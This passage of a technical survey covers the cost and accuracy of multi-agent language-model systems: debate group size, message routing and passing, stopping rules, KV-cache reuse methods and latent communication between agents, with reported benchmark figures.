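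Siboni and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. When 32 agents searched for their own paragraphs, so several agents or none might hold a given fact, the router still led by 19 to 32 points. When the number of necessary facts grew with the group, accuracy fell from 99% with eight agents to 17% with 64. In the 64-agent groups, an agent needed up to 16 facts from others and received 14.2 on average. Even agents that received every fact answered correctly only 20% of the time, so combining the facts had become as hard as delivering them.

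The router also forwards false evidence. One planted false sentence lowered the Qwen group's accuracy from 88% to 82%.

The router's biggest limitation is that it drops anything an agent has worked out, such as a plan, a piece of code or the result of a calculation, because these don't appear in any agent's original evidence. For such work, a developer could apply the same idea to files and documents with identifiers, sending each version once to the agents that lack it, but these experiments didn't test that.

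### Message Passing Language Models

Agents can also decide whom to write to. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) let a model write four kinds of instruction in its output: start new workers, send a message to named workers, wait for messages from named workers, and stop. A small program carries out these instructions. Workers keep their text between messages, so they don't have to start again each time.

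The paper compares this with two other designs. In a serial design, one model does all the work in a single chain of reasoning. In a fork-join design, a parent starts workers, collects all their results, and starts new workers for the next round. Suppose the task takes $R$ rounds, there are $N$ workers, each needs messages of $m$ tokens from $k$ others per round, and a worker's own reasoning grows in proportion to what it receives. Up to a constant factor, the longest context in each design is

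| Design | Longest context | Text it has to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial | $RNkm$ | The reasoning of all workers in all rounds |
| Fork-join | $RNm$ | One message from every worker in every round, held by the parent |
| Message passing | $Rkm$ | One worker's reasoning and the messages from its $k$ contacts |

The longest context is therefore shorter than in fork-join by a factor of $N/k$. These bounds don't measure the total cost. The contexts of the $N$ message-passing workers together still contain about $RNkm$ tokens, as many as in the serial design, but each context fits in the model's window and the workers can run in parallel.

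Sudoku shows the idea clearly because each cell depends only on its own row, column and box. Liu and colleagues gave every cell a worker. A worker lists the values its cell could still take. If only one is left, it sends that value to its neighbours and the parent, and stops. Otherwise it waits for news. In an ordinary 9×9 puzzle, a worker has 20 neighbours among the 80 other cells. The researchers trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on examples of each design:

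| Puzzle | Message passing | Fork-join | Serial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 100%, 2.1 s | 100%, 2.9 s | 99%, 4.5 s |
| 9×9 | 100%, 14.9 s | 93%, 59.6 s | Too long to train |
| 16×16 | 92%, 118 s | Too long to train | Too long to train |
| 25×25 | 72%, 1,017 s | Too long to train | Too long to train |

GPT-5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, solved four out of 20 of the largest puzzles without tools. The small model had been trained on the exact procedure, using puzzles chosen to suit it, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model reasons better. But it shows that a design with short contexts can handle problems too large for the other designs' contexts.

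Addressing messages also adds to the text workers write. On 9×9 puzzles, message contents made up 8% of what the workers wrote, while the instructions around them made up 68%, presumably because each instruction lists its recipients by number. On 25×25 puzzles, where workers reason for longer, the shares were 0.9% and 23%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the design, without any training, on questions about very long documents. Each worker read one part and sent the parent a summary, and the parent could ask a worker further questions. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this took 102 seconds per question, compared with 224 for a fork-join system. Average accuracy was about 47% for both, but on questions about code repositories it was 28% with message passing and 52% with fork-join. Sudoku's rules determine who needs to hear from whom, but in open-ended work the agents have to guess, which Liu and colleagues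 name as a main limitation.

### When the missing link carried the decisive fact

Any method that removes links can cut off the one agent that knows something essential. Suppose 16 agents form a ring, each reads its two neighbours, and the debate lasts four rounds. A fact held by one agent can reach at most six of the other 15, and only if each agent along the way repeats it. If agents instead read two random peers, each of the other 15 has a 13% chance of reading the fact directly from its holder in any one exchange.

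Siboni and colleagues measured this effect by limiting their router to messages from six random peers. On their hardest puzzles with 16 Qwen agents, accuracy fell from 87% to 45%. On HiddenBench, the limit made no difference with 16 agents but lowered accuracy from 91% to 79% with 32.

More sophisticated selection may not help, because its signals are poor indicators of which agent holds a rare fact. Keeping only the answer with the lowest perplexity discards the evidence of every other agent. CortexDebate gives less weight to small or less confident models, and an agent whose evidence contradicts the others' may well be less confident. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks won't reveal this problem, because those benchmarks give every agent the whole question.

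If all agents have the same information, having each agent read two random peers is a sensible default for a large group, unless a shared cache makes it cheaper for every agent to read all the others. If the agents hold different evidence, it is safer to keep every link and use the source of each passage to remove repeated text. In either case, a developer can give one agent a fact that settles the question and check the logs to see whether that fact reaches the agents that decide.

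## Setting the number of agents and rounds

Shortening messages or sending them to fewer agents reduces how much agents read. Using fewer agents or rounds also reduces how much they write, which accounts for most of the cost once agents stop exchanging full traces. Whether the savings justify dropping an agent or a round depends on how much accuracy it was adding.

### A token-budget theory of debate

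Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, work out the best number of agents when a single limit covers everything an agent reads and writes. Let $W$ be that limit in tokens, $n$ the number of agents, $q$ the length of the question, $m$ the length of a message and $c$ a small fixed overhead. With a latest-round history, each agent's remaining room for reasoning is

$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

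Each extra agent therefore takes $m$ tokens of reasoning room from all the others. How much this hurts depends on how long a solution needs to be. To find out, the researchers ran a single agent many times and cut off its output at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was near zero when the agent couldn't finish a solution, rose steeply around the usual solution length, and then levelled off. They fitted this S-shaped ability curve with

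$$\beta(g) = p_{\max}\,\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the accuracy with unlimited room, $g_0$ is the room at which the agent reaches half of that accuracy, and $\kappa$ sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, $g_0$ was 256 tokens, close to the median solution length of 264.

The other half of the theory concerns voting, where correlated errors make each extra vote worth less than an independent one. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors, $n$ agents are worth

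$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent agents, a number called the effective sample size. It can never exceed $1/\rho$. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, $\rho$ was about 0.35, so five agents are worth 2.1 independent ones and no number of agents is worth more than 2.9. For Gemma-3-12B on competition maths, $\rho$ was about 0.77, and the ceiling is only 1.3.

Voting also helps only if the right answer is more common than the leading wrong one. If a share $c_w$ of errors falls on that wrong answer, the right answer's margin over it is $\delta = \beta - c_w(1-\beta)$. When $\delta$ is negative, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues combine $\delta$ and $n_{\text{eff}}$ into an index, $S = \delta\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, and choose the group size that maximizes it.

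### Why the best group has about five agents

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the question averages 128 tokens, a message 320 and the overhead 64. The fitted curve has $p_{\max} = 0.874$, $g_0 = 256$ and $\kappa = 6.9$. With a window of 2,000 tokens, and taking $c_w$ as 0.4 (the measured values were 0.35 to 0.43), the formulas give:

| Agents | Room to reason | Accuracy of one agent | Margin $\delta$ | Effective sample size | Index $S$ |
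| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 0.82 | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.16 | 2.18 | −0.24 |

Adding the first few agents does almost no harm, because each agent still has far more tokens than it needs. Adding a sixth leaves each agent with 208 tokens, fewer than a typical solution takes, and accuracy falls sharply. If $n$ can take fractional values, the index peaks at $n = 4.9$, the optimum that Nguyen and colleagues report for this model and task.

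The index peaks at five agents. Using four lowers it slightly, but using six ruins the debate, so a developer who is unsure of the message length should pick the smaller group.

### The test on 980 settings

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of 500 questions. They used seven windows, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight agents, for a total of 980 combinations. For each combination, they compared a debate with one round of revision to self-consistency with the same window and number of agents.

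Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 915 of the 980 settings (93%). It was clearly better in 57% of settings, debate was clearly better in 0.5%, and chance could explain the difference in the rest. A single agent did at least as well as debate in 47% of settings.

These counts make debate look worse than it would with a well-chosen group size, because they include many sizes that nobody should choose. For example, with eight agents and a window of 1,200 tokens, the peer messages alone come to 2,240 tokens, so the researchers had to give each agent a minimum of 64 tokens to write in. Averaged over all settings, debate scored 55.0% and self-consistency 69.3%. At the best debate size for each window, debate scored 67.8% and self-consistency 69.4%. A single agent averaged 64.5%.

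The gap also depends on the window. With a 1,200-token window, self-consistency led by 42 points, or by 13.7 points if the settings that hit the 64-token minimum are excluded. In another test, with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was under one point at 6,000 tokens and remained small enough to be due to chance up to 32,000.

In this theory, debate can beat self-consistency only if reading peers raises the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited room. If the rise is $\Delta p$, and $\phi$ is the share of its ceiling that an agent reaches with a given amount of room, debate needs

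$$\Delta p\,\phi(g_{\text{debate}}) > p_{\max}\left[\phi(g_{\text{alone}}) - \phi(g_{\text{debate}})\right]$$

With five agents in the example above, a rise of 0.6 points would be enough. But Nguyen and colleagues found that reading one peer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, while it raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1. Whether reading helps seems to depend on the model, so a developer has to measure it.

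The theory is most useful for choosing a size when few tokens are available for calibration. With 1 to 2 million tokens, sizes chosen from single-agent runs came within 1.4 points of the best size on average. Rules that used the same number of tokens on actual debates missed by 2.7 to 7.4 points, because those tokens covered only a question or two. With 16 million tokens, a rule that tested sizes in actual debates and repeatedly discarded the worse half did slightly better than the theory. The theory failed badly in one case, Gemma-3-12B on commonsense questions, where it mostly predicted that a group would beat a single agent, but no group did in any of the 49 settings.

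### When the window is large

If each agent has a large enough window of its own, reading doesn't reduce the room it has for reasoning, so $m$ is effectively zero in the theory. The index then has no peak and keeps rising toward the limit set by $\rho$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way because it has separate limits for input and output.

Open-weight models often have smaller context windows, which input and output share. With a window of 131,072 tokens and a latest-round history, about 14 agents could exchange the running example's 8,000-token traces and each have 16,000 tokens left for output. If they exchanged 600-token summaries instead, the window would allow about 190 agents.

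For most current systems, cost limits the number of agents before the context window does. With $\rho$ at 0.35, going from five agents to ten raises the effective sample size only from 2.1 to 2.4 but quadruples the number of message tokens.

### Turns, overhead and success in agent teams

The theory covers questions that an agent can answer in one go. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that take many steps with tools, such as browsing the web, analysing company filings and fixing software. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt.

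| Arrangement | Turns | Extra turns | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 67.7 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 42.4 |
| Debate among peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 23.9 |
| Lead agent with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 21.5 |
| Lead agent plus peer messages | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 13.6 |

A turn is one cycle of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns "coordination overhead" and sometimes describe them as extra tokens, but the percentages match the turn counts exactly.

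The last column is useful only for comparing rows. A success rate of 46.6% at 4,800 tokens per attempt would be about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens, so 67.7 can't be a literal count. The budgets were equal and the success rates nearly equal, so reasoning tokens alone can't explain the fivefold gap between the first and last rows. The measure presumably includes other text. By this measure, debate was about 35% as efficient as the single agent, and the most elaborate arrangement was 20% as efficient.

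The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve is

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The last two are extrapolations, since the teams behind the fit had no more than four agents. Even at three agents, the average ranged from 11.4 turns without messages to 26.1 with debate. From this curve, Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little reasoning beyond three or four agents. Their own test of larger teams doesn't support such a firm limit. In that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a lead agent tapered off after five.

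The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a lead agent with workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On a crafting task in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse, with independent agents succeeding 17.0% of the time. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

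Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reflects this conclusion. I'd treat the 45% figure as a reason to test a single agent first. The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks, and there are exceptions both above and below it. Debate added 3.5 points on office tasks, even though a single agent already scored 62.9%. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4%, and using a lead agent with workers lowered the score by 6.6 points.

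### Why one study found an optimum near eight

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications, including a shop and a library system. Average token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents for most applications and with six for a cinema booking system.

Total tokens still rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more than four. The average per agent falls as long as each new agent adds fewer tokens than the current average. If one agent used 20,000 tokens and eight used 10,000 each, for example, the average would halve but the total would quadruple to 80,000. The study also didn't measure the quality of the applications in this comparison, so it can't show whether the additional agents were worth the extra tokens.

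The optima in these studies differ largely because each one answers a different question:

| Study | What limits the agents | What the study optimizes | Best size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One 2,000-token window for reading and writing | Accuracy of a vote | 4.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Equal reasoning budget for the whole team | Success on tasks with tools | 3 to 4 by extrapolation |
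| Wu and colleagues | No fixed token budget | Tokens per agent | 6 to 8 |

A developer who pays for every token and cares about the result needs a fourth measure, the total cost of reaching a given accuracy.

Counting calls can be similarly misleading. Wu and colleagues also designed a team of agents with a central coordinator and compared it with MetaGPT, an older system that simulates a software company. The coordinated team made 10 calls per application instead of 15 but used four times as many tokens, because each call produced much more code. It also completed 84% of the required functions, compared with MetaGPT's 51%.

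### Stopping a debate with a sequential test

The best number of rounds varies by question, so a program can decide after each round whether to continue. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data.

After each round, a judge model reads the agents' latest answers and scores their agreement, $s$, from 0 to 1. The developer has already run some debates with known answers and fitted two distributions to the scores, $f_1$ for debates that ended with the right answer and $f_0$ for those that ended with a wrong one. The program keeps a running total,

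$$\Lambda = \sum_r \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

which rises when the scores look like those of a successful debate. With a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the program accepts the answer when $\Lambda$ reaches 2.94 and declares the debate unresolved when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise it runs another round, up to a limit of eight.

With the distributions in the paper's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, so the debate stops at once. A score of 0.65 adds only 1.50, so the agents need a second round. Another 0.65 then brings the total to 2.99 and ends the debate. A first score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, so the program marks the question as unresolved and can pass it to a stronger model or a person.

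The real test used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 also acting as the judge:

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
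| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 |

Compared with five fixed rounds, the rule cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 on GSM8K but raised it by a factor of 2.1 on MMLU. The difference arose because the judge's scores in the calibration data tracked correctness only on GSM8K, where they averaged 0.85 for debates that ended correctly and 0.38 for the others. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 for correct debates and 0.95 for the others, because the agents agreed just as firmly on wrong options as on right ones. The MMLU scores therefore carried no information about correctness, so $\Lambda$ rarely moved far enough to end a debate early.

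A developer can spot this problem before deployment by comparing the two sets of scores. If they overlap almost completely, a fixed number of rounds is cheaper. The comparison needs enough failed debates, however. The calibration used 40 questions per task, which at the error rates in the table would include about two or three failures on MMLU and at most one on GSM8K. Collecting debates until a few dozen have failed makes more sense than stopping at a fixed number of questions.

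The plain vote used three calls and did as well as either kind of debate on both tasks. For these models and questions, stopping after round 1 would have been the most effective rule.

### Stopping on agreement, swapping or deadlock

A program can also stop without a judge by comparing the final answers. Aegean does this by waiting for a majority that lasts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, use two different models and stop as soon as they agree, which often happens before any messages are sent. If the models disagree, they debate for up to four rounds while the program watches for two signs that the debate is going nowhere:

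- In swapping, each agent adopts the other's previous answer, so the pair goes from A and B to B and A, and then back again.
- In deadlock, both agents keep their answers and still disagree.

When either pattern occurs twice in a row, or the rounds run out, the program has five other agents vote. Some of them answer from scratch, and the rest read a summary of the debate.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 82.5% at 2,137 tokens per question, compared with 79.0% at 6,111 tokens for an ordinary debate among Qwen agents. Self-consistency with Qwen scored 78.1% with only 1,376 tokens. On MMLU, the questions divided as follows:

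| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers agreed | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the pair | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by five others | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

The first check ends the debate on questions where the models already agree. The one-fifth of questions that went past this check used about 60% of the tokens. Turning it off doubled the token count and left accuracy unchanged. But nearly half of all errors were on questions where the models agreed, and no later stage could correct them. The check also depends on using different models. With two copies of the same model, accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%.

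Detecting swapping and deadlock cut the tokens per question on MMLU from 2,753 to 1,977 with no loss of accuracy. For the questions that remained, adding voters seemed to help more than adding rounds. On GPQA, the score was 55.1% with a limit of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six. It was 53.0% with three voters, 54.0% with five and 56.6% with seven. The GPQA set has only 198 questions, so these differences amount to a small number of answers.

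### Choosing agents and rounds from a pilot

A developer can settle most of these choices with a pilot by running the cheap tests first. The procedure below assumes that all agents run on one model and see the same evidence.

1. Collect about 120 questions with known answers that are as hard as the real ones. Use half to choose a design and keep the other half to check it.
2. Have a single agent answer each question in the first half eight times, and save the answers and their lengths. If one answer is accurate enough, use one agent.
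3. Draw groups of three, five and seven from the saved answers and count their votes. This costs nothing and shows where extra agents stop helping. If accuracy is flat from three to seven, the errors are too strongly correlated for more copies to help, and a different model is a better use of the money.
4. Work out how much room each agent will have in the last round, using the longest messages and the chosen history. Twice the median answer length was enough for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the fitted curve reaches 99% of its ceiling at that point. For Gemma-3-12B on competition maths it reaches only 84%, so it is safer to allow for the longest answers in the sample.
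5. Run debates with the smallest promising group for four rounds, using saved answers as round 1, and record every agent's answer after each round. One set of debates then gives the accuracy for every limit from one round to four. Keep a round only if it corrects clearly more group answers than it spoils.
6. Try a larger group only if step 3 showed a gain from extra votes or if the debate beat the vote. Changing the group size changes what agents read, so each size needs its own debates.
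7. Replay possible stopping rules on the recorded answers, and check any agreement rule for shared mistakes.
8. Calculate the cost per question of each design that is accurate enough, choose the cheapest, and run it once on the second half of the questions.

In the running example, at Fable 5.2's prices, step 2 would cost about $156 for 60 questions. Debates with summaries among four agents would cost about $340. Using saved answers as round 1 would reduce that by nearly a quarter, provided those answers already include summaries.

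A pilot of sixty questions can't reliably detect small differences between designs. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Testing the designs on the same questions narrows the margin, but a two-point lead is about one question, which is too little to justify paying for another agent or round.

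## Reusing computation and sending internal states instead of text

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers pays for machine time and memory instead of tokens. They can also control things that a provider's customers can't, for example what stays in the KV cache and what one agent passes to another. Cache reuse lets an agent skip processing text that another agent has already processed. In latent communication, agents send internal states instead of text, so the sender may not have to write a message.

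Cache reuse saves little time when agents write a lot. In the running example, reading took about 10 of the debate's 410 seconds with full traces, so perfect reuse would shorten the debate by about 2%. Saving memory is a better reason to reuse caches. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kB of keys and values per token at 16-bit precision. In round 4 with a full transcript, each agent reads 96,500 tokens, so the four agents' caches would take up about 51 GB of an 80 GB graphics card, and the model needs another 16 GB.

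### Why the same message gets different keys and values

Ordinary prefix reuse, or prompt caching, stops at the first token that differs between two inputs. If the same message appears after that token in both inputs, its keys and values differ between them.

Reusing a message's stored keys is harder when its position changes. Most open-weight models encode a token's position by rotating its key by an angle that depends on that position. A message that starts at token 200 in one input and token 900 in another therefore has differently rotated keys. A server can correct this exactly by rotating the stored keys by the difference in angle. Values aren't rotated, so they don't need this correction.

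The other is context. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so in every later layer the same words have slightly different keys and values when they follow a critic's instructions than when they follow a planner's. No simple operation removes this difference, and getting the exact keys and values requires a new prefill.

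Putting the shared text first avoids both problems. The methods below suit agents with long private histories, because a server would have to reprocess those histories each round if they came after the new messages.

### How KVCOMM corrects reused entries

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KVCOMM*, estimate the effect of context from earlier examples. They found that when the preceding text changes, the keys and values of similar tokens shift by similar amounts. Their system treats each agent's input as a template, with fixed instructions and slots for the question and the other agents' messages. It works as follows:

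1. Before any question arrives, the server processes the fixed parts of every template and stores their keys and values.
2. For each new message, it obtains the base entries, which are the keys and values the message has with nothing before it.
3. It looks through a pool of up to 20 earlier messages for the same slot, called anchors. Each anchor comes with its base entries and its offsets, the measured differences between those entries and the correct ones in each agent's input.
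4. If the new message is longer than every anchor, or no anchor stands out as similar, the agent processes its whole input in the ordinary way. The server saves the measured offsets as a new anchor.
5. Otherwise, the server rotates the stored keys to their new positions and adds a weighted average of the anchors' offsets. Values need only the offsets.
6. It corrects the fixed text after the slot in the same way, joins the pieces and starts decoding.

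For a stored key $k$ that the server has already rotated, step 5 is

$$\hat{k} = k + \sum_{a} w_a\,\Delta k_a$$

where $\Delta k_a$ is the offset of anchor $a$, and the weights $w_a$ add up to 1 and are largest for the most similar anchors.

The speed test ran five Llama 3.1 8B agents on one H100 graphics card. Each agent received 1,000 tokens of user input and 512 tokens of instructions, wrote 512 tokens, and passed them to the agents after it. The fifth agent's wait for its first token fell from 429 to 55 milliseconds. The first agent had no messages to reuse, and its wait fell only from 126 to 114 milliseconds.

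Decoding took about 21 milliseconds per token, so writing 512 tokens takes nearly 11 seconds. At that rate, the fifth agent's whole turn would fall from about 11.2 to 10.8 seconds, or by about 3%.

Ye and colleagues compared accuracy with ordinary prefill and with CacheBlend, an earlier method that recomputes the 20% of tokens whose entries differ most and reuses the rest. These are the results with five agents:

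| Test | Ordinary prefill | KVCOMM | CacheBlend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.7% | 79.6% | 57.1% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 85.1% | 83.2% | 32.9% |

CacheBlend scored 82.0% on GSM8K with two agents, so its errors seem to build up as the number of agents grows. The CacheBlend figures come from the KVCOMM team's own implementation, which may differ from the original.

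With five agents, an agent could reuse all its entries in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. With four agents on GSM8K, a looser similarity rule raised the share from 73% to 98%, while accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.8%. On MMLU with four agents, rotating the keys without adding the correcting offsets gave 43.1% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the full method.

KVCOMM keeps messages readable, but its results are approximate and every agent has to run the same model. It also uses memory to store anchors. With Llama 3.1 8B, each anchor for a 512-token message takes 67 MB for the base entries, plus 67 MB of offsets for each agent that reads the message. A full pool of anchors for a message read by four agents would take about 6.7 GB.

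### TokenDance's shared processing of a round

KVCOMM corrects each agent's input separately, even when every agent receives the same messages. *TokenDance* (Bian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) processes a whole round together. The method is mainly meant to fit more agents into memory, because a server that keeps agents' caches between rounds soon runs out of space.

The program puts a separator between messages so the server can recognize a message wherever it appears. The server then groups agents whose inputs have the same length and rotates the stored keys for the whole group in one operation. At one chosen layer, it computes fresh keys, compares them with the stored ones, and finds the positions where the two differ most. It recomputes the keys and values at those positions for each agent and keeps the stored ones elsewhere. By default, this method applies CacheBlend's correction to a group.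 With ten agents, grouping made prefill up to 2.57 times faster than correcting the agents one at a time.

The resulting caches are nearly identical, so TokenDance stores one in full as the master. For every other agent, it stores only the 32-token blocks that differ from the master. In one round with Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 53 blocks differed, out of the 500 to 700 in a typical full cache. This made each additional cache 11.2 times smaller, so ten agents need the space of about $1 + 9/11.2 \approx 1.8$ full caches. With the 14B model, each additional cache was 17.5 times smaller. When an agent runs again, the server applies the differences as it loads the master, one layer at a time.

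Bian and colleagues tested TokenDance on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They replayed logs from two social simulations, GenerativeAgents and AgentSociety, and counted how many agents the server could handle while finishing each round within 1.5 seconds. TokenDance supported up to 2.7 times as many agents as the widely used open-source server vLLM with prefix caching.

The gain depended on the load. On AgentSociety with the 7B model, at four requests per second, TokenDance supported four agents and vLLM three. On GenerativeAgents at 16 requests per second, TokenDance supported eight agents, CacheBlend four and vLLM two. The fourfold difference over vLLM is larger than the headline figure of 2.7, so it is unclear which comparison produced that figure.

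At 80 tokens per second, a limit of 1.5 seconds also restricts each message to about 120 tokens. A debate with 8,000-token traces would spend almost all its time decoding, so the main benefit would be the memory saved. The saving also shrinks as agents' private histories make up more of their inputs.

The quality test compared text from TokenDance and vLLM with random sampling turned off. The outputs stayed identical in three of eight scenarios and eventually diverged in the other five. Bian and colleagues attribute the differences to CacheBlend. A changed sentence may not matter much in a social simulation, but CacheBlend's results on GSM8K and HumanEval make it a risky default for maths or code. TokenDance can use other correction methods, so a developer could try a more accurate one.

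### Reuse between adapted copies of one model

Developers often specialize agents with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a shared model. Two agents with different adapters have different caches even when their inputs are identical. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) separates the cached values into a part from the shared model and a part from the adapter. On the same text, the shared parts were almost the same across agents, while the adapter parts were nearly unrelated.

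LRAgent therefore stores the shared part once. An adapter reduces its input to a few numbers, eight in these tests, and then expands them, so the server can store just those eight and delay the expansion until it is needed. In the basic version, each agent still has to run old text through the model to compute its own eight numbers. In the faster version, the adapters use the same weights for the reduction step, so agents can share those numbers too and process only new text.

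Jeon and colleagues tested three agents, one for planning, one for using tools and one for reviewing. Compared with separate caches, the faster version lowered average accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while sharing whole caches without correction lowered it by up to 5.3 points. On a 33,700-token task with Llama 3.1 8B, the total wait for first tokens fell from 38.9 to 9.2 seconds. Their throughput figures imply that the time for the whole task fell from about 49 to 20 seconds. Writing took 10 or 11 seconds either way, so its share of the total time rose from a fifth to more than half.

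Most of the text in that test came from tools, so agents that write more would save a smaller share. The agents also started with identical instructions, and the faster version requires adapters trained for it. As with KVCOMM, the messages remain readable.

### What agents can send instead of text

Cache reuse can't reduce writing, because the sender has already written the message. Latent communication can. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 works and classifies them partly by what they send and how it enters the receiver. The sizes below are for Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision:

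| What the sender passes on | What it contains | How it enters the receiver | Size per position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | Vectors in the form the model uses for input tokens, sometimes a blend of several likely tokens | Among the receiver's input tokens | 8 kB |
| Hidden states | A layer's output for a token, which reflects the text before it | Among the input tokens, usually through an adapter, or added to the receiver's own states at some layer | 8 kB |
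| KV cache | Keys and values from every layer | In front of the receiver's own cache, as if it had already read the sender's text | 131 kB |

Papers in this area often note that a hidden state can hold about 40,000 bits, while choosing one token conveys about 15. These figures are capacities, and they don't show how much of the information the receiving agent can use.

### Interlat's hidden states

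*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Interlat. One agent plans household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and another carries them out. The planner sends the final-layer hidden state for each token of its plan instead of the text. A small trained adapter converts the states, and the second agent reads them between two marker tokens.

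The full version doesn't save any writing, because the planner has to generate the plan to produce the hidden states. The researchers therefore trained a planner to feed each hidden state back in as its next input, without choosing a word, and to stop after a fixed number of steps. These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B:

| What the receiver gets | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Time to make the message |
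| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | – |
| Text plan, with a receiver trained on such plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | – |
| All hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| 128 trained steps | 68.1% | 62.9% | 2.25 s |
| 8 trained steps | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |

The fastest version cut the time to make a message by a factor of 46. The 24-fold speed-up that Du and colleagues highlight comes from running eight steps, without the extra training, in 0.39 seconds. On unseen tasks, eight steps did slightly worse than no message, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The receiver still has to write out its actions, so the whole task speeds up by less than these factors.

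A receiver's score can improve even if it doesn't use the message's content, so *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) recommends also testing the receiver with a message from a different problem. Interlat passes this check. When its receiver was given hidden states from another task, the success rate fell to 61.4% on seen tasks and 61.9% on unseen ones, about the same as with no message.

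On MATH, Interlat scored 36.9%, while the agent trained on text plans scored 38.4%. Interlat can connect different model families. A Llama receiver trained on hidden states from Qwen succeeded on about 71% of tasks. But the training is essential, and success fell to about 4% without the adapter.

### LatentMAS's shared cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that avoids training by running every agent on the same model. After an agent reads its input, a fixed matrix, calculated once from the model's weights, converts its final hidden state into the form of an input token. The agent processes this as its next input and repeats the cycle for up to 80 steps. The next agent puts the resulting KV cache in front of its own, and only the last agent writes text.

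The tests covered nine benchmarks, with a pipeline of planner, critic, refiner and solver and with three specialists who report to a summarizer. Compared with agents that exchanged text, LatentMAS wrote 70.8% fewer output tokens in the pipeline and 83.7% fewer with the specialists, and ran 4 and 4.3 times as fast. These are some pipeline results for Qwen3-8B, showing accuracy, output tokens and seconds per run:

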